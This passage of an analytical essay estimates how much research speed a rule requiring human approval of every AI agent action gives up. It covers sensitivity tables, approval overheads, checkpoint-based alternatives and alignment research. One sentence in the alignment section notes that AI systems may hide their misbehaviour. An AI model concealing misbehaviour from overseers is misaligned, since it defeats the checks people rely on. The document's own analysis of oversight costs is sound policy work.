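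*Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) describes a project in which a researcher spent about 80 hours over ten days using agents to write and evaluate multiple-choice exam questions. Although agents wrote all the questions, the researcher spent 52.5% of that time building and running the system that produced them, 15% designing the evaluation and analysing the results, and 10% framing the problem.

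In the worked example, a researcher who delegates spends 54% of the remaining hours on judgement. That share appears to have been much smaller in the exam-question project, so either the project needed less judgement or the agents sped up the engineering by much less than 3x. We can't tell which from one project, and this one had an unusually large technical system for its size.

METR may already have better data. It asked the 349 technical workers in its survey how they divided their time, but hasn't yet analysed the answers. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, recommend that AI companies track researchers' time with automatic software, though somebody would have to build it first. Until better data is available, a coding share anywhere from 20% to 60% is defensible, and 40% is a compromise.

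### Low and high estimates

The speed that the rule gives up varies widely with the inputs chosen from the evidence. At the low end, the researcher spends as little time on code as the developers in *Time Warp*. Coding under the rule is 1.27x as fast, as in the Google trial, and delegation adds the 39% that Sarkar found when Cursor made its agent the default. At the high end, the researcher codes for 60% of the time, and delegation makes coding 8x as fast, the figure Kwa's method gives for Anthropic if code and thinking are neither complements nor close substitutes.

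| | Low-cost case | Worked example | High-cost case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of coding | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of reading | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Share of analysis | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Share of judgement | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Coding speedup, rule / delegation | 1.27x / 1.77x | 1.2x / 3x | 1.2x / 8x |
| Reading speedup, rule / delegation | 1.5x / 2x | 1.5x / 3x | 1.5x / 3x |
| Analysis speedup, rule / delegation | 1.2x / 1.5x | 1.2x / 2x | 1.2x / 3x |
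| Overall speedup under the rule | 1.13x | 1.17x | 1.21x |
| Overall speedup with delegation | 1.27x | 1.79x | 3.64x |
| Speed given up | 1.12 | 1.54 | 3.0 |
| Slowdown in research progress | 1.06 | 1.27 | 1.83 |

Few researchers are likely to be at either end of the range, because every input would have to be wrong in the same direction. The case where the rule gives up the most speed is less plausible, because its 8x figure comes from counting lines of code at a company that has organised its work around agents.

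Changing one input at a time in the worked example shows which ones matter.

| Input | Range | Speed given up |
|---|---|---|
| Share of judgement | 50% to 10% | 1.31 to 1.89 |
| Speedup of delegated coding | 1.5x to 8x | 1.24 to 1.81 |
| Speedup of coding under the rule | 2.26x to 1.09x | 1.26 to 1.60 |
| Speedup of delegated analysis | 1.2x to 10x | 1.41 to 1.72 |
| Speedup of delegated reading | 1.5x to 10x | 1.41 to 1.64 |

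The estimate depends most on the share of judgement and the speed of delegated coding, which affect it by about the same amount. The 1.5x at the bottom of the coding range is also the lowest figure for any staff member in METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026). Going from 1.5x to 3x raises the speed given up by 0.30, slightly more than the 0.27 added by going from 3x to 8x. After that, the researcher's remaining hours are mostly judgement, so the share of judgement matters more as agents improve.

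The exponent on labour affects how much the lost speed slows research, but not how much speed is lost. With the worked example's factor of 1.54, the rule slows research by a factor of 1.14 if the exponent is 0.3 and 1.35 if it is 0.7.

### Why the cost could be smaller

Somebody has to check the work with or without the rule. If the researcher who delegates needs four extra hours to check what the agents did, the week's work takes 26.3 hours instead of 22.3, and the rule slows the work by a factor of 1.30 instead of 1.54. With 12 extra hours, delegating is no faster. The 3x speedup for delegated coding already includes whatever checking the 24 developers did, but they seem to have checked less when they used the agent.

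Checking can easily take that long. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study of the company's own workforce, estimates that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human reviewers long before it becomes too hard for experts to understand.

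Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, similarly argues that developers can't read code as fast as AI now writes it. Woodruff sees confirmation in the results of a paper by the Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton, who used records from 720,542 engineers at 655 firms.

A researcher who skips the checking saves the 12 hours, but is then responsible for work they haven't seen, and some of the errors will cause delays later. The comparison is fair only if both researchers are equally confident in their results.

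Managing agents also takes time that the worked example leaves out. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a news article on the Anthropic study, reports that the share of employees' interactive sessions devoted to managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. Technical staff who don't manage people spend 16% more time in meetings than a year ago. If delegation made all the judgement and communication in the example take 16% longer, the speed given up would be 1.42. Anthropic's rapid growth probably accounts for some of the extra meetings, so 16% may be too high.

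The slowdown in METR's first trial is another reason for caution. If delegated coding ran at 0.84x speed while the researcher believed it was saving time, the week's work would take about 36 hours with delegation and 34.3 hours under the rule, so the rule would make the researcher slightly faster. This was plausible with the tools of early 2025 but is much less likely now.

The rule also restricts what the AI may do without limiting how good its answers are. Most of the evidence for 1.2x comes from tools of 2022 to 2024, which completed lines or short functions. A current model can return a complete, working script from one request, which the researcher can paste and run in a minute. If that makes coding under the rule 2x as fast, the speed given up falls to 1.30. No trial has tested today's best models with experts who use them only for answers, which may be the largest gap in the estimate.

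The rule would also leave some delays unchanged. *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026) recorded how AI agents spent their time while they tried to improve other models by training them. Waiting for training and grading took 76% to 91% of the elapsed time on competition mathematics problems and 35% to 95% on a test of command-line work. If waiting takes 80% of a project and the rule triples the length of everything else, the project takes 1.4 times as long.

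### Why the cost could be larger

Each approval takes little time, but frequent approvals stop the expert from doing anything else. The agent in the previous section works for 100 minutes and needs 20 minutes of instructions and review. If it takes one action a minute and each approval takes 15 seconds, the approvals add 25 minutes, so the task needs 45 minutes of the expert's attention, 2.25 times as much. But few people can concentrate on something else when a request interrupts them every minute. If the expert just watches the agent, the task takes 120 minutes of their time, six times as much as with delegation.

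The rule therefore gives up the most speed where people run several agents at once, which seems to be becoming more common. Epoch AI estimates that among 41 collaborators on Codex, the share of working days with at least 24 hours' worth of human work rose from 1.0% in the last quarter of 2025 to 8.2% in the second quarter of 2026. This isn't causal evidence, but someone approving every command probably couldn't reach such a total.

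In the Anthropic study, Claude sessions spent about 80% of their elapsed time waiting for input from a person. Without any waiting, they would have finished five times as fast. But Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Almost nothing is lost when an agent sits idle if the researcher is doing something more useful in the meantime, so the 80% doesn't measure how much research was lost.

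The rule more clearly loses time on nights and weekends. Suppose a researcher has six training runs of three hours each, and each needs a small correction based on the one before. If the researcher works from nine to five and has to approve every correction, they can start runs at 9:00, 12:00 and 15:00 on Monday and again on Tuesday, and they see the final result on Wednesday morning. An agent that may act on its own finishes at 3:00 on Tuesday, so the researcher sees the result at 9:00 that day, a full day earlier. The researcher spends about the same number of hours on the work either way.

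The same applies to looking after large training runs. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Epoch AI, 2026) lists more than sixty tasks in AI research, including catching problems in a run and bringing it back on course. Under the rule, an agent could wake someone but could not restart the run. Laboratories already have people on call for such problems, so the loss would be partly their sleep and partly idle time on expensive chips.

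If researchers shift their time towards the work AI has made faster, the speed given up rises from 1.54 to 1.73 under the Cobb-Douglas formula. The higher figure measures value, and it holds only if the extra code and analysis remain useful.

Better models could widen the gap. If delegated coding, reading and analysis all became twice as fast as in the worked example and speeds under the rule stayed the same, the speed given up would be 2.0. But better models would also speed up work under the rule. If they raised those speedups to 1.5x for coding, 2x for reading and 1.5x for analysis, the speed given up would be 1.7. The 1.8x gain from a newer model in METR's pilot suggests that changes of this size can happen within a year.

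A looser rule could avoid much of the slowdown. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. It recommends human decisions at set points, chosen by how risky and how reversible an action is, along with monitoring and batch review. In the example of the 100-minute task, five one-minute checkpoints would raise the time that needs the researcher's attention from 20 minutes to 25. The checkpoints protect against bad outcomes only if people choose them well, because an agent can also do harm through many small steps that nobody thought worth checking.

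### What if AI works unattended?

In the comparison so far, the researcher who delegates still does all the judging, which limits the gain. If 30% of the work stays with people at its old speed, even instant coding, reading and analysis can't give more than 1 ÷ 0.3, or 3.3x. The researcher under the rule already works at 1.17x, so the one who delegates can be at most about 2.9 times as fast.

Unattended use removes this limit, because the AI also decides what to try and what the results mean. The table shows the most speed the rule could give up as people's share of the work shrinks, if work under the rule stays at 1.17x.

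| Share of work left to people | Highest possible speedup | Highest speed given up | Highest slowdown in research progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.3x | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| 10% | 10x | 8.6 | 3.3 |
| 5% | 20x | 17 | 4.8 |

If AI did all the work, human time would no longer limit the speed. Computing power still would, and the last column may understate that limit because Greenblatt's formula doesn't account for experiments that take weeks to run. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, AI researchers who considered full automation expected large experiments to remain a bottleneck because of the computing power and time they need. Small experiments can't always replace large ones, because some algorithms work only at large scale or only at small scale.

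Greenblatt and Lifland still expect a very large speedup from fully automated AI research. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D*, one of them puts it at a minimum of roughly 10x, with a best guess of about 20x. The 1.17x speedup for researchers under the rule amounts to about 1.09x in research progress, so by that best guess the rule would make progress slower by a factor of about 18. The estimate is for an imagined company with 200,000 AI researchers, each as good as the best human and 50 times as fast. No such company exists, so the factor of 18 describes a possible future loss, not a current one.

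The nearest real examples are small. *Closing the empirical loop* (2025) describes a system of more than 50 agents that carried out studies with human participants, from the idea to the manuscript. Each study took about 17 hours of computer time, not counting data collection, while people typically need weeks or months. Like the 19-second ratings of medical studies, this comparison is between machine hours and human hours. It also doesn't show whether the studies were worth doing.

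The *TASTE* experiments suggest that agents are weak at that kind of judgement for now. *TasteVal* (2026) tests a related skill directly and compares AI with human experts. A model plays a researcher who may only choose experiments and interpret the results, while a separate agent writes and runs the code. The model gets 40 hours of computing on one chip and 120 hours in total, so it has to decide which experiments are worth running on the chip. If models come to match experts on tests like this, the 30% in the estimate will stop being a fixed limit, and the speed lost to the rule could rise quickly.

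### Is alignment research different?

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and much of it is hard to check. A developer can test whether a program runs faster, but no test shows whether a model is honest when it is unobserved. Chan and colleagues argue that safety research may be harder to speed up than capabilities research because safety is harder to measure and AI systems may hide their misbehaviour. A safety researcher who delegates an analysis may therefore have to redo much of it to trust the answer.

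The estimate changes a lot with inputs that reflect this. Suppose a safety researcher spends 20% of their time on each of coding, reading and analysis, and 40% on judgement. Delegation makes coding and reading 2x as fast, but analysis only 1.3x as fast because the results need checking. The speedups under the rule are the same as in the worked example. A 40-hour week's work then takes 34.7 hours under the rule and 30.2 with delegation, so the rule gives up a factor of 1.15 in speed, which slows research progress by a factor of only 1.08. These inputs are guesses, since nobody has timed safety researchers working either way.

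Some alignment work can be scored, and the rule may slow that work as much as it slows ordinary coding, or more. The agents that worked as safety researchers at Anthropic could try many methods without asking anyone, and they would have tried far fewer if a person had had to approve every step.

If a whole laboratory adopted the rule, it would therefore probably slow capabilities work more than the safety work that is hardest to check. If only the safety teams adopted it, perhaps because they trust agents less, they would fall behind colleagues who delegate, slightly on questions of judgement and much more on work that can be scored. Chan and colleagues add that researchers could use the hours AI saves to oversee its work, but could just as well use them to build more capable models.
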